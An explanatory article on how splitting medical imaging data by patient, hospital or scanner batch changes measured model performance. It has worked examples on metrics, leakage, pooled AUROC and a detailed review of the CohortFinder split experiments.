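# How splitting medical images by hospital, scanner or other batch changes measured model performance

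## What are batch effects, and how can a dataset be split around them?

A batch effect is a systematic technical difference between groups of images that is unrelated to the patients' biology. For example, two hospitals can digitise slices of the same tumour and get one pinker image and one more purple image, because their laboratories use different dyes and their scanners use different lamps. A pathologist can usually ignore the difference, but a machine-learning model learns from any pattern in the pixels that helps it predict the label, so it may learn the colour along with the disease. How much this affects the model's score depends on how its developers split the images into training and test sets. If both sets include images from both hospitals, the test images have the same colours as the training images. If one hospital's images are only in the test set, the model is tested on colours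 it wasn't trained on. The same model design can score quite differently on the same collection of images depending on which split is used.

### Training, validation and test data

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match the labels that experts gave to a set of images. A large network can fit those images almost perfectly, partly by memorising them, so its score on them says little about the next patient. Developers therefore hold some images back. In the usual arrangement the training set fits the model, the validation set guides choices about it (which architecture, when to stop training, where to put the cut-off for a positive result), and the test set stays untouched until those choices are final. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, are strict about the last part: a team that looks at its test score, changes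 something and looks again has turned the test set into more development data. (Usage wobbles here. Medical papers often write "external validation" for a test on patients from somewhere else.)

Medical datasets are often small, and the score on a small test set can vary widely depending on which cases are in it. In a constructed teaching example from Baygin and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% across twenty random test sets of 18 cases each. Cross-validation reduces this problem. The developers divide the data into, say, five equal folds, train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. Every case then counts towards the score, but the procedure produces five models, and their average score describes the training method more than any one model.

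These splits work only if there is no leakage, which occurs when training uses information about the test cases that would not be available in real use. Leakage can be subtle. For example, a team that computes its brightness correction from all the images before splitting them lets the test images influence the model.

### How the scores are counted

For a yes-or-no question, such as tumour or no tumour, each case is one of four types. A true positive (TP) is a tumour that the model flags, and a false positive (FP) is a healthy case that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a tumour that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is a healthy case that it does not flag. For example, if 20 of 100 cases have a tumour and the model flags 25 cases, 16 of them correctly, then TP is 16, FP is 9, FN is 4 and TN is 71.

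| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 0.87 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.64 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.71 |
| IoU (intersection over union) | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.55 |

Accuracy overstates a model's performance when one answer is common. A model that never flagged anybody would score 0.80 here. Balanced accuracy reduces this problem by averaging the recall of each class, which gives 0.84 in the example and 0.50 for the model that never flags anybody. IoU is mostly used for segmentation, where the model has to outline a tumour or an organ. The four bins then hold pixels instead of patients, and IoU measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

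AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so it needs no cut-off. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

### Where the technical differences come from

To make a digital image of tissue, a technician fixes the sample in formalin, cuts it into sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, stains them (usually with haematoxylin, which is blue-purple, and eosin, which is pink) and scans the slides. The review *Machine learning methods for histopathological image analysis* describes variation in the delay before fixation, the concentration of the formalin, the time spent in it, the thickness of the sections, the maker and lot of the stain, and the age of the reagents. Laboratories that follow a standard staining protocol can still get different colours.

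Scanners also change the image. Their optics affect sharpness, their light sources affect contrast, and the manufacturer's software alters the image further, for example by compressing it, according to *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025). Leica, Hamamatsu and 3DHistech scanners each write a proprietary file format with its own compression, and saving small crops from these files as JPEGs adds artefacts that depend on the quality setting, according to *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*.

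In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating batch effects from biological differences. They chose one case of each of 14 tumour types, cut serial sections from a single tissue block per case, and sent them to 30 British hospital laboratories to stain in their usual way. They then scanned the returned slides on three makes of scanner. When they plotted the colours, the samples grouped largely by scanner and much less by laboratory. The plot does not show exactly how much each contributed, but it suggests that hospital alone does not define a batch.

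An MRI scanner's manufacturer, field strength (measured in tesla, T), software and timing settings all change how the same organ looks. In *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*, Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025) scanned each of 20 healthy volunteers on six 3 T machines from three manufacturers. They matched the protocols as closely as they could, but some machines could not run the same sequences as the others. They note that, for some brain measurements, the difference between scans of one person on two scanners has been comparable to the difference between people.

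In ordinary clinical data, batches can differ in several ways at once. *A Multi-center Gadolinium-ethoxybenzyl-diethylenetriamine Pentaacetic Acid (Gd-EOB-DTPA) MRI Dataset with Expert Annotations* describes liver scans from three hospitals and eight scanners, about 92% of them at 3 T and the rest at 1.5 T. One hospital used both Siemens and Philips machines, and the other two used only Siemens. The second hospital recorded an echo time (one of the timing settings) of 2 milliseconds for all 94 of its cases, and the third recorded it for none. CT batches can differ in tube voltage, slice thickness and reconstruction software, and X-ray batches in detector, exposure, processing and anything the radiographer leaves in the frame. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) summarises work by DeGrave and colleagues, who found that COVID-19 models for chest X-rays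 relied on hospital-specific markers instead of signs in the lungs.

File properties alone can reveal where an image came from. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) examined a popular public collection of brain MRI images whose tumour-free pictures came from a different source than its tumour pictures. A simple classifier trained only on properties such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings, with no anatomical information, separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. This doesn't prove that image networks do the same with this collection, because they never read file headers, but resizing and compression also leave traces in the pixels that a network can detect. A feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being a sign of the disease is called a shortcut.

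The same classifier performed very differently on a collection of children's chest X-rays. It scored 0.992 in cross-validation within the training images but 0.496, no better than chance, on the official test images, because the shortcut existed only in the training images.

Hospitals also differ in whom they treat. A cancer centre sees more advanced tumours than a district clinic. This difference in case mix (the proportions of disease, severity and patient types) is a real difference between patients, not a batch effect. A hospital label reflects both case mix and batch effects, which makes them hard to separate.

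Harmonisation means processing images or features so that different sources look alike. Stain normalisation does this for slide colours. ComBat, a statistical method that began in genetics, does it for measurements taken from scans. As Warrington and colleagues describe it, ComBat models each scanner's effect as an added constant and a multiplying factor, and corrects for both while allowing for the patients' age and sex.

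### Crops, patients, scanners, hospitals

Medical images are grouped at several levels. One slide yields thousands of small crops, one patient may have several slides or dozens of MRI slices, one scanner handles many patients, and a hospital may own several scanners. Developers can split the data into training and test sets at any of these levels, and the choice determines what the two sets may still have in common.

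The image-level split is the lowest level and assigns images, tiles or cell crops at random, so data from one patient, or even one slide, can be in both the training and test sets. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) examines a variant of this in retinal photographs, where one patient's two eyes can be in different sets.

Even slides from the same institution can be told apart. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) ran tiles from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient at one institution, through seven existing pathology models. A classifier using the models' output identified a tile's slide of origin 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Cancer grading was 72% to 80% accurate when the classifier was trained on other tiles from the same slide, but 47% to 60% accurate on a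 new slide, even though the classifier was then trained on eight slides instead of one.

Measured performance also drops when images are split by patient. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, used 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people, some with leukaemia and some without. The same classifier had an AUROC of 0.920 when the cells were split at random and 0.880 when all of each person's cells stayed on one side of the split. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, compared image-level and patient-level splits with folds matched on size and on the number of each tumour type. Balanced accuracy was 0.032 to 0.046 higher under the image-level split for all four networks.

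Older results show larger drops. The review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* cites a study by Yagis and colleagues in which accuracy on one brain MRI dataset fell from 94% to 66% once they stopped splitting by slice. Rahman (2026), in *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, reports a fall from nearly 100% to between 60% and 81% on functional MRI (scans of brain activity) from 40 people. The stricter test set held only four of them, so the lower figures are rough.

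Sometimes having the same patients in the training and test data barely changes measured accuracy. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, found that an image-level split of a retinal scan dataset left 75% to 76% of the test patients in the training data too, yet accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher than with a patient-level split, less than the variation from run to run. They call the comparison only indicative, since the image-level runs came from an earlier version of their software and used different test images. The gap may be small partly because the dataset has only about 2.5 images per patient, which leaves less of each patient to memorise. That can't be the whole explanation, because the leukaemia data have nearly 150 cells per person and the gap there was modest.

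An image-level split also makes the result look more certain than it is. Baygin and colleagues give the usual approximation: N images, with m from each patient and a correlation ρ between images of the same patient, carry about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. In their example, 600 segments of brain-wave recordings, 20 from each of 30 people, with ρ at 0.6, carry about as much information as 48 independent segments.

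There is little reason to split by image when the model is meant for new patients. The leak from having the same patient's images in both the training and test sets can be small, but confirming that requires running a patient-level split as well. The splits worth comparing all keep each patient's images in one set.

### Three ways to divide whole patients

Take twelve patients, four each from hospitals A, B and C, and set aside about a quarter of them for testing.

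| Split | Training patients | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Random patient split (one possible draw) | A1, A3, B1, B2, B3, B4, C1, C2, C3 | A2, A4, C4 |
| Batch-balanced split | A1, A2, A3, B1, B3, B4, C2, C3, C4 | A4, B2, C1 |
| Batch-separated split | A1, A2, A3, A4, B1, B2, B3, B4 | C1, C2, C3, C4 |

A random patient split draws whole patients by lot and ignores the hospital. A batch-balanced split represents every hospital in proportion on both sides, here with one test patient from each. In a batch-separated split each hospital lies wholly in the training data or wholly in the test data. (The test set is one patient larger in that row because hospital C has four patients and they have to stay together.)

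By chance, the random draw in the table includes no test patients from hospital B. Of the 220 ways to pick three test patients out of twelve, only 64 (29%) take one from each hospital, and in 12 all three come from the same hospital. With hundreds of patients per hospital, the proportions even out and a random patient split looks much like a batch-balanced one, but the split stays uneven for small hospitals and rare scanners.

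Fan, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *CohortFinder*, call the random split the average case, the balanced split the best case and the separated split the worst case. These labels suit their aim of training a better model by showing it the full range of technical variation. They suit other aims less well, such as showing that a model works at a new centre. Baygin and colleagues argue that data cannot support such a claim when the same centres appear in both the training and test sets, so the separated split is the right test for it.

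A batch-effect group is any set of images that share technical traces. A label such as hospital or scanner can define the groups. Where labels are missing or too coarse, Fan and colleagues find the groups by clustering the images on measures of image quality.

Cross-validation can also keep batches separate. In leave-one-source-out cross-validation, each hospital or scanner is the test set once, which would take three rounds for the twelve patients above. Thirty hospitals would take thirty rounds, many with tiny test sets, so researchers often use preserved-site cross-validation instead. They might divide the hospitals into three folds of about ten, keeping all of a hospital's patients in the same fold and grouping the hospitals so that each fold has a similar share of positive labels.

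A "preserved-site" split keeps all the images from each site together, so no test hospital appears in the training data. The split is therefore batch-separated, although its name could suggest a batch-balanced split with the same mix of sites on both sides. It balances only the labels.

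## What does the score from each kind of split measure?

A test score estimates how well a model will do on future patients. With data from several hospitals, it can estimate performance either on new patients at the hospitals that supplied the training data or on patients at a hospital that supplied none. *Look before you leap* (2015), a paper on evaluating models by cross-validation, recommends first stating what the score is meant to estimate. This step is easy to skip because the software prints a score whether or not you do it.

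### Two targets

Suppose the images come from n sources. Let S₁ be the score that a model would get on a very large number of new patients from source 1, S₂ the same for source 2, and so on. Known-source performance is the average of these scores over the sources in the data:

known-source performance = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ

The weights add up to 1. Equal weights count every hospital the same, while weights proportional to patient numbers count large hospitals more. The choice can change the result noticeably. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2014) studied a model that predicts death after brain injury, using 2,081 patients from 35 European centres. The model's average c-index, a measure like AUROC that also works for survival times, was 0.75 with equal weights and 0.84 with more weight on centres with more precise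 estimates.

New-source performance is the average over sources that are not in the data:

new-source performance = average of S over the unseen sources where people might use the model

Geras and Sutton (2013), in *Multiple-source cross-validation*, treated each source as a random draw from an unknown population of sources and worked out what two kinds of cross-validation estimate. A random split estimates the expected error of a model trained on patients from all n sources and tested on a new patient from one of those sources. Leave-one-source-out estimates the expected error of a model trained on n − 1 sources and tested on a patient from a newly drawn source.

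The random-draw assumption is hard to meet. Three university hospitals in one country, for example, are not a random sample of the world's hospitals, and no split of their data can show how well a model would perform in a rural clinic.

### One score, two biases

The bias of a reported score is its expected value minus the target:

bias = expected value of the reported score − target

The expected value is the average over the datasets the developers might have collected and the ways they might have split them. The score overstates the model's performance when the bias is positive for accuracy or AUROC, or negative for an error rate.

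Baygin and colleagues constructed a teaching example with three centres of 200 examinations each. Cross-validation that mixed the centres gave an accuracy of 93.0%. Holding out each centre in turn gave 89.0%, 80.0% and 61.0%, an average of 76.7%. If 93.0% and 76.7% are the true values of known-source and new-source performance, the score of 93.0% is an unbiased estimate of known-source performance but overestimates new-source performance by 16.3 percentage points. The score is calculated correctly and no patient is in both the training and test sets, so the only mistake would be to claim that the model will be 93% accurate at a new hospital.

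Real recordings of the heart's electrical activity show the same pattern. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) found that random cross-validation overestimated performance at new sources, while leave-one-source-out cross-validation gave estimates that had almost no bias but varied more.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population. For a random patient split, that population is patients from the same hospitals, in about the same proportions. Leaving hospitals out changes the population, so researchers still have to choose which error they want to estimate.

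### What changes along with the split

Moving from a random patient split to a batch-separated one changes three things at once.

Test cases from different hospitals can also differ in how hard they are to classify. A hospital whose patients are either clearly healthy or severely ill is an easier test than one with many borderline cases, even if its images look the same. For models that output a risk, *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes a way to isolate this effect. Researchers calculate the c-index that the model would have if its predicted risks were exactly right, for both the development patients and the new ones. Any difference between the two values comes from case mix, because the calculation assumes that the model is correct for both groups.

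The training data change too. Holding out a hospital removes its colours, scanners and patients from the training set, so the model that developers test has seen less variety than a model trained on everything. It may be a worse model. (This is why leave-one-source-out can slightly underestimate the model that a team finally releases, which normally trains on all the hospitals.)

If one hospital has more disease than another, the technical traces in its images predict the label. A random patient split preserves this link in the test set, so relying on it raises a model's score. In a batch-separated split, the link may be missing from the test set or even reversed.

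### Two hospitals, worked in full

Hospital A has 100 patients, 80 of them diseased. Hospital B has 100 patients, 20 of them diseased. The two hospitals' images differ in colour. A model trained on patients from both has learned only to recognise the hospital, so it flags every patient from A as diseased and none from B.

A random patient split with cross-validation gives each patient one prediction. The 80 diseased patients at A are true positives and the 20 healthy ones are false positives. The 20 diseased patients at B are false negatives and the 80 healthy ones are true negatives. Accuracy is 160/200, or 0.80. Precision and recall are both 80/100, and IoU, counted over patients instead of pixels, is 80/120, or 0.67. A batch-balanced split gives the same expected scores because it also puts patients from both hospitals in both the training and test sets.

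When the same model is trained on hospital A alone, all the training images have A's colour, so colour can't separate diseased from healthy patients, and the best remaining guess is the more common label. At hospital B, the model flags all 100 patients and is right for 20 of them. When trained on B alone, it flags nobody at A and is right only for the 20 healthy patients. Its precision at A is undefined (0/0).

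A second model bases its predictions on signs of the disease, not on which hospital the image came from. At any hospital, it correctly classifies 75% of diseased patients and 75% of healthy ones.

| Model | Split | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | Random patient split | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Hospital only | Train on A, test on B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
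| Hospital only | Train on B, test on A | 0.20 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reads disease | Random patient split | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Reads disease | Train on A, test on B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Reads disease | Train on B, test on A | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

A team that picks the model with the better score under the random patient split picks the one that has learned nothing about the disease. Under the batch-separated split the other model wins easily. (Its precision and IoU still differ between the two hospitals, because both measures depend on how common the disease is.)

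The score of 0.20 is so low because the two hospitals have mirror-image disease rates. A model that gave everyone the same answer would score 0.50 at a third hospital where half the patients have the disease. Two hospitals are enough to show that the shortcut fails elsewhere, but they give a poor estimate of the average score at new hospitals.

### Pooled and within-source AUROC

The hospital-only model has an AUROC of 0.80 under the random patient split, even though it can't rank two patients from the same hospital. The 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients form 10,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The AUROC is the fraction of these pairs that the model ranks correctly, with a tie counting as half.

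- In 6,400 pairs the diseased patient is from A and the healthy one from B. The model ranks all of these correctly.
- In 400 pairs the diseased patient is from B and the healthy one from A. The model ranks all of these wrongly.
- In 3,200 pairs both patients are from the same hospital. They tie, which adds 1,600.

The total is 8,000 out of 10,000. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50.

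More than two thirds of the pairs compare patients at different hospitals, but doctors at A seldom have to decide whether one of their patients is more likely to be ill than a patient at B. van Klaveren and colleagues argue that when a model supports decisions within a centre, the within-centre figure is the relevant one. The known-source AUROC, defined above as an average over the known sources, is 0.50 for the hospital-only model, so the pooled AUROC of 0.80 is too high even for known hospitals. Pooled accuracy doesn't have this problem, since it is the average of the hospitals' accuracies weighted by size. But the model gets a pooled accuracy of 0.80 by giving every patient at a hospital the same answer, and its balanced accuracy within each hospital is 0.50.

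Pooling can also push AUROC too low. In the leave-one-source-out version, the model trained on A gives every patient at B a high score, and the model trained on B gives every patient at A a low one. Each model has an AUROC of 0.50 on its test hospital. If the developers pool the scores from both hospitals, the AUROC is 0.20. They can avoid this by calculating AUROC for each hospital and averaging the results.

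The AUROC that a source label alone can reach depends only on the number of diseased and healthy patients at each source, so developers can calculate it before training anything. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, give the formula:

source-only AUROC = (H + T/2) / (P × N)

P and N are the total numbers of positive and negative cases. H is the number of positive–negative pairs in which the positive case comes from the source with the higher disease rate. T is the number of pairs in which the two rates are equal, including pairs from a single source. For the two hospitals, the result is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000, or 0.80. Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting this result from a model's score or treating it as a ceiling. It measures how well the source alone separates positive from negative cases, and a particular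 model may use more or less of that information.

One study tested the effect of differing base rates on five collections of speech recordings, with 590 speakers and depression rates from 11% to 52%. The source-only AUROC was 0.697. Across six ways of representing the speech, pooled cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.629 to 0.725, while holding out whole collections gave 0.434 to 0.475, no better than guessing. For one speech network, WavLM-Base, removing speakers until every collection had a depression rate of 19% shrank the gap between the two scores from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing about as many speakers without evening out the rates left the gap at 0.209, so the smaller sample didn't cause the drop. The interval for the 0.023 gap is fairly wide, from −0.067 to 0.115, but the difference in base rates clearly accounts for much of the original gap in this case.

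### The same effect in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues describe a real case similar to the two-hospital example. They trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% were. Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

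They also tested the network on X-rays from a third source, Indiana University's hospital network, where it scored 0.815. Because this figure comes from a single source, the fair comparison is with the single-source scores of 0.805 and 0.733, and the network did no worse at Indiana than at the original sources. The Indiana score is imprecise because only 39 images had pneumonia (the 95% confidence interval is 0.745 to 0.885), and the patients there may have been easier to classify. Even so, much of the apparent drop from 0.931 to 0.815 seems to come from pooling two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates.

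In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues isolated the link between source and label. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
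| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The pooled and Indiana scores agreed when the rates were equal. As the rates moved apart, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. The numbers of hospitals and patients stayed the same, so neither less varied training data nor a smaller sample can explain the pattern. By Polak and colleagues' formula, predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUROC of 0.76 in the first and last rows. The shortcut probably made the model worse as well as inflating its score, since the network trained on the most uneven data did worst at Indiana. The Indiana scores are too imprecise to estimate how much worse.

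### When the hospital doesn't predict the label

If half the patients at each hospital in the worked example were diseased, the hospital-only model would score 0.50 under every split, because the hospital would not predict disease. A model that detects the disease itself could still do worse at a new hospital.

Suppose a model classifies tissue by one feature, how dark it is. At the training hospitals, darkness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and averages 50 for healthy tissue and 70 for tumour. With a cut-off of 60, the model gets 84% of each group right. A new hospital's stain makes everything 10 points darker, so healthy tissue there averages 60 and the model flags half of it as tumour. The model now catches 98% of tumours, but if the two groups are the same size, accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.74 and precision from 0.84 to 0.66. AUROC stays at 0.92 because the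 stain darkened all the tissue by the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking. A stain that darkened tumour and healthy tissue by different amounts could lower AUROC too.

The benchmark Camelyon17-WILDS consists of small patches of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. Its developers evened out the numbers of tumour and normal patches (*WILDS*, 2020), so knowing the hospital should help little in predicting the label. Scores still fall sharply on hospitals left out of training. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network trained on three of the hospitals had an accuracy of 0.966 on other patches from those hospitals, and 0.787 and 0.673 on the two unseen ones.

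Unfamiliar images explain only part of that fall. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the patches behind the 0.966 come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. This is an image-level split, so the score includes whatever the network gained from having already seen each slide. Slide overlap can't explain the difference between the two unseen hospitals, because the same network had seen slides from neither. The benchmark's developers chose the lower-scoring hospital as the official test set because its patches looked the most different, so 0.673 is closer to a hard case than to an average over new hospitals.

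### Why repeating a split doesn't help

Developers often repeat a random split many times and report the average, which reduces the noise from the choice of test patients. In the original two-hospital example, suppose the test set is a random 40 of the 200 patients. The hospital-only model's accuracy varies from draw to draw around 0.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.057, so a single split could easily give 0.75 or 0.85. The average of 100 such splits has a standard deviation of about 0.006. More repetitions would bring the average closer to 0.80, not to 0.20, because every draw puts patients from both hospitals in the training data.

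A narrow spread across mixed-centre folds can therefore make a score look like trustworthy evidence about new hospitals. In Baygin and colleagues' three-centre example, accuracy in the ten mixed-centre folds ranged only from 91.7% to 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Across the three held-out centres, the standard deviation was 14.3 points. The smaller figure reflects how much accuracy depends on which patients land in which fold, not how the model would perform at a new hospital. Even for the known hospitals, it is an unreliable measure of uncertainty because the folds share most of their training data. Bates and colleagues found that this can make the usual confidence intervals from cross-validation far too narrow.

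Collecting more patients from the same hospitals doesn't change what each split measures either. Geras and Sutton tested this by classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, treating each of ten product categories as a source. As they added reviews and categories, the leave-one-source-out estimate converged to the true error on an unseen category. The random-split estimate converged to a lower value, so it understated that error.

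## What happened when the same data were split all three ways?

Fan and colleagues built CohortFinder, a free program that sorts patients into batch-effect groups and then splits them into training and test data. To test it, they split the same patients three ways (batch-balanced, random and batch-separated), using the same network design and training settings each time. Models performed best on average with the balanced split, but its advantage was mostly over the separated split and came mostly from one of the three tasks.

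### How CohortFinder sorts patients

CohortFinder starts with a long list of numbers for each image, produced by one of two quality-control programs, HistoQC for tissue slides or MRQy for scans such as MRI. Some of the numbers are settings, such as a slide's magnification or an MRI scan's echo time and number of slices. Others describe features of the picture, such as brightness and contrast, or measure faults such as air bubbles, pen marks and noise.

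The program then reduces each list to two numbers with UMAP, a method that places images with similar lists close together on a flat map. Fan and colleagues chose it partly because it can add new images to an existing map, while the older method t-SNE has to redraw the whole map each time, and the result can look very different.

Next, k-means clustering divides the map into k groups, a number the user chooses. The algorithm picks k centre points, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Because the result depends on where the centres start, CohortFinder repeats the clustering for a more stable result. It treats each cluster as a batch-effect group and draws patients at random from every group in the proportion the user asked for. The whole process takes a minute or two on a laptop.

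Grouping images by their measurements instead of by hospital or scanner labels can also group them by disease, because the measurements depend on the patient as well as the machine. A slide packed with tumour cells takes up more of the blue-purple dye than a slide of healthy tissue, so slides in a cluster may share a disease pattern as well as a stain. This does little harm in a balanced split, since most teams would want to spread severe cases evenly anyway. In a separated split, the groups can differ in case mix too, so a low score may result from differences in patients as well as in staining or scanning.

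If the user does have labels, such as hospital, CohortFinder can test whether they can be predicted from the measurements. It trains one random forest (many decision trees that vote) on the real hospital labels and another on shuffled ones. If the real labels are no easier to predict than the shuffled ones, the measurements show no sign of a hospital batch effect.

### Three tasks, nine models each

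| | Kidney | Colon | Rectum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Biopsy slides | Tumour slides | MRI scans |
| Task | Outline the tubules | Label patches as cancer or not | Outline the tumour |
| Patients | 116 | 352 | 166 |
| Sources | 25 sites | 21 institutions | 10 scanners at 2 hospitals |
| Patients in the "external" test set | 25 | 21 | 10 |
| Patients left for development | 91 | 331 | 156 |

A U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, was used for the kidney and rectum tasks, and a classifier called DenseNet was used for the colon patches. Although 38 laboratories processed the kidney tissue, there was little variation in scanning because a single centre scanned all the slides, on two scanners.

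Fan and colleagues first set aside one randomly chosen patient from each site or scanner as an external test set, then divided the remaining patients into three folds in three different ways.

For the balanced split, k was the number of patients divided by three. The 91 kidney patients gave 31 clusters of about three patients each, and the patients in each cluster went to different folds. The same rule gives about 110 clusters for the colon task and 52 for the rectum task. Clusters this small are more like matched triplets of patients whose images look alike, and don't correspond to hospitals or scanners.

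For the separated split, they set k to 3 and used each cluster as a fold. In the kidney task, this produced folds of 31, 30 and 30 patients. A batch-effect group therefore has about thirty patients in this split and about three in the other split that used clusters. For the random split, they ignored the clusters and assigned patients to three folds at random.

The researchers trained each model on one fold and tested it on the other two, the reverse of normal cross-validation, so a kidney model was trained on only about 30 patients. In the separated split, each model was also trained on a single cluster, with a narrow range of colours and contrasts, instead of the two clusters that normal cross-validation would have provided. This makes the experiment a harsher test of batch separation than leaving out one hospital of many.

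With three models for each split, each task had nine models. Fan and colleagues also ran all nine on the external test set.

### What the models scored

The F1 scores in Fan and colleagues' 2023 preprint, averaged over the models, were as follows.

| Task | Test data | Separated | Random | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | Other folds | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Kidney | External set | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
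| Colon | Other folds | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Colon | External set | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Rectum | Other folds | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Rectum | External set | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

On the external set, the balanced models beat the separated ones in all three tasks (p < 0.01, meaning a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the splits were equally good). The random models also beat the separated ones for kidney and colon (p < 0.01). The balanced models clearly beat the random ones only for rectum (p < 0.01). The p-values for that comparison were 0.71 for kidney and 0.09 for colon.

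Nearly all of the drop occurred in the colon task, where the separated score was 0.30 below the random score on the other folds. The kidney gap was 0.02. It may be smaller because a single centre scanned all the kidney slides, or because tubules have a distinctive shape that doesn't change with the stain. The results are consistent with either explanation.

I would not lean on the p-values for the rectum, and a reader shouldn't either, because they may be too small.

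In the preprint's plots, each point is one MRI slice for the rectum, one region of a slide for the kidney (three per patient) and one slide for the colon. If the tests count the data the same way, the rectum result treats many slices from only ten patients as independent. The colon comparison doesn't have this problem because it uses one slide per patient.

Fan and colleagues write in both versions of the paper that the separated split gave the worst results on every measure in every task. The preprint's summary table fully supports this only for the colon. On the other folds of the rectum task, the separated models had a higher F1 than the random ones (0.62 against 0.60) and the highest precision of the three. In the kidney task, the separated models had slightly higher precision than the balanced ones.

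### The colon folds one by one

The scores behind the 0.54 average for the separated colon split range very widely. This table gives each model's F1 on each group of patients and on the external set.

| Trained on | Tested on group 1 | Tested on group 2 | Tested on group 3 | External set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | – | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Group 2 | 0.75 | – | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Group 3 | 0.66 | 0.03 | – | 0.80 |

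A team that ran only one of these six tests could have reported a score anywhere from 0.03 to 0.87. Both extremes came from testing on group 2, so group 2 is not simply a hard group. The model trained on group 1 scored 0.87 on it, while the model trained on group 3 scored 0.03 and missed 98% of the cancer patches. Reversing that last test, by training on group 2 and testing on group 3, gave 0.54.

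The random folds ranged from 0.80 to 0.87, and the balanced folds from 0.82 to 0.89. Both kinds of mixing removed the failures, and balancing added little beyond random mixing.

The external scores are just as uneven. Two of the three separated models scored 0.86 and 0.80, about as well as the random ones (0.77, 0.82 and 0.84), but the other scored 0.26, which pulled the separated average down to 0.64. That low score is hard to explain, because the same model had scored 0.75 and 0.54 on the two groups it hadn't trained on. All 21 institutions count equally in the external set, so small institutions with unusual slides weigh more there than in the folds. Luck could also explain some of the low score, since there were 21 patients and one training run per fold.

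In the rectum task, most of the balanced split's lead over the random split also comes from one weak model. On the external set, the random-split models scored 0.69, 0.66 and 0.55, and the balanced-split models scored 0.69, 0.71 and 0.65. The weak random-split model drew its outlines too large, with a recall of 0.88 but a precision of 0.45. It may have had an unlucky mix of patients, which balancing should prevent, or an unlucky training run. Repeating the training on the same fold with different random starting values would help show which.

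### What the external set measures

Despite the name, the external patients came from the same sites and scanners as the development patients, except where a site had only one patient. The external set therefore measures performance on known sources, with every site or scanner weighted equally.

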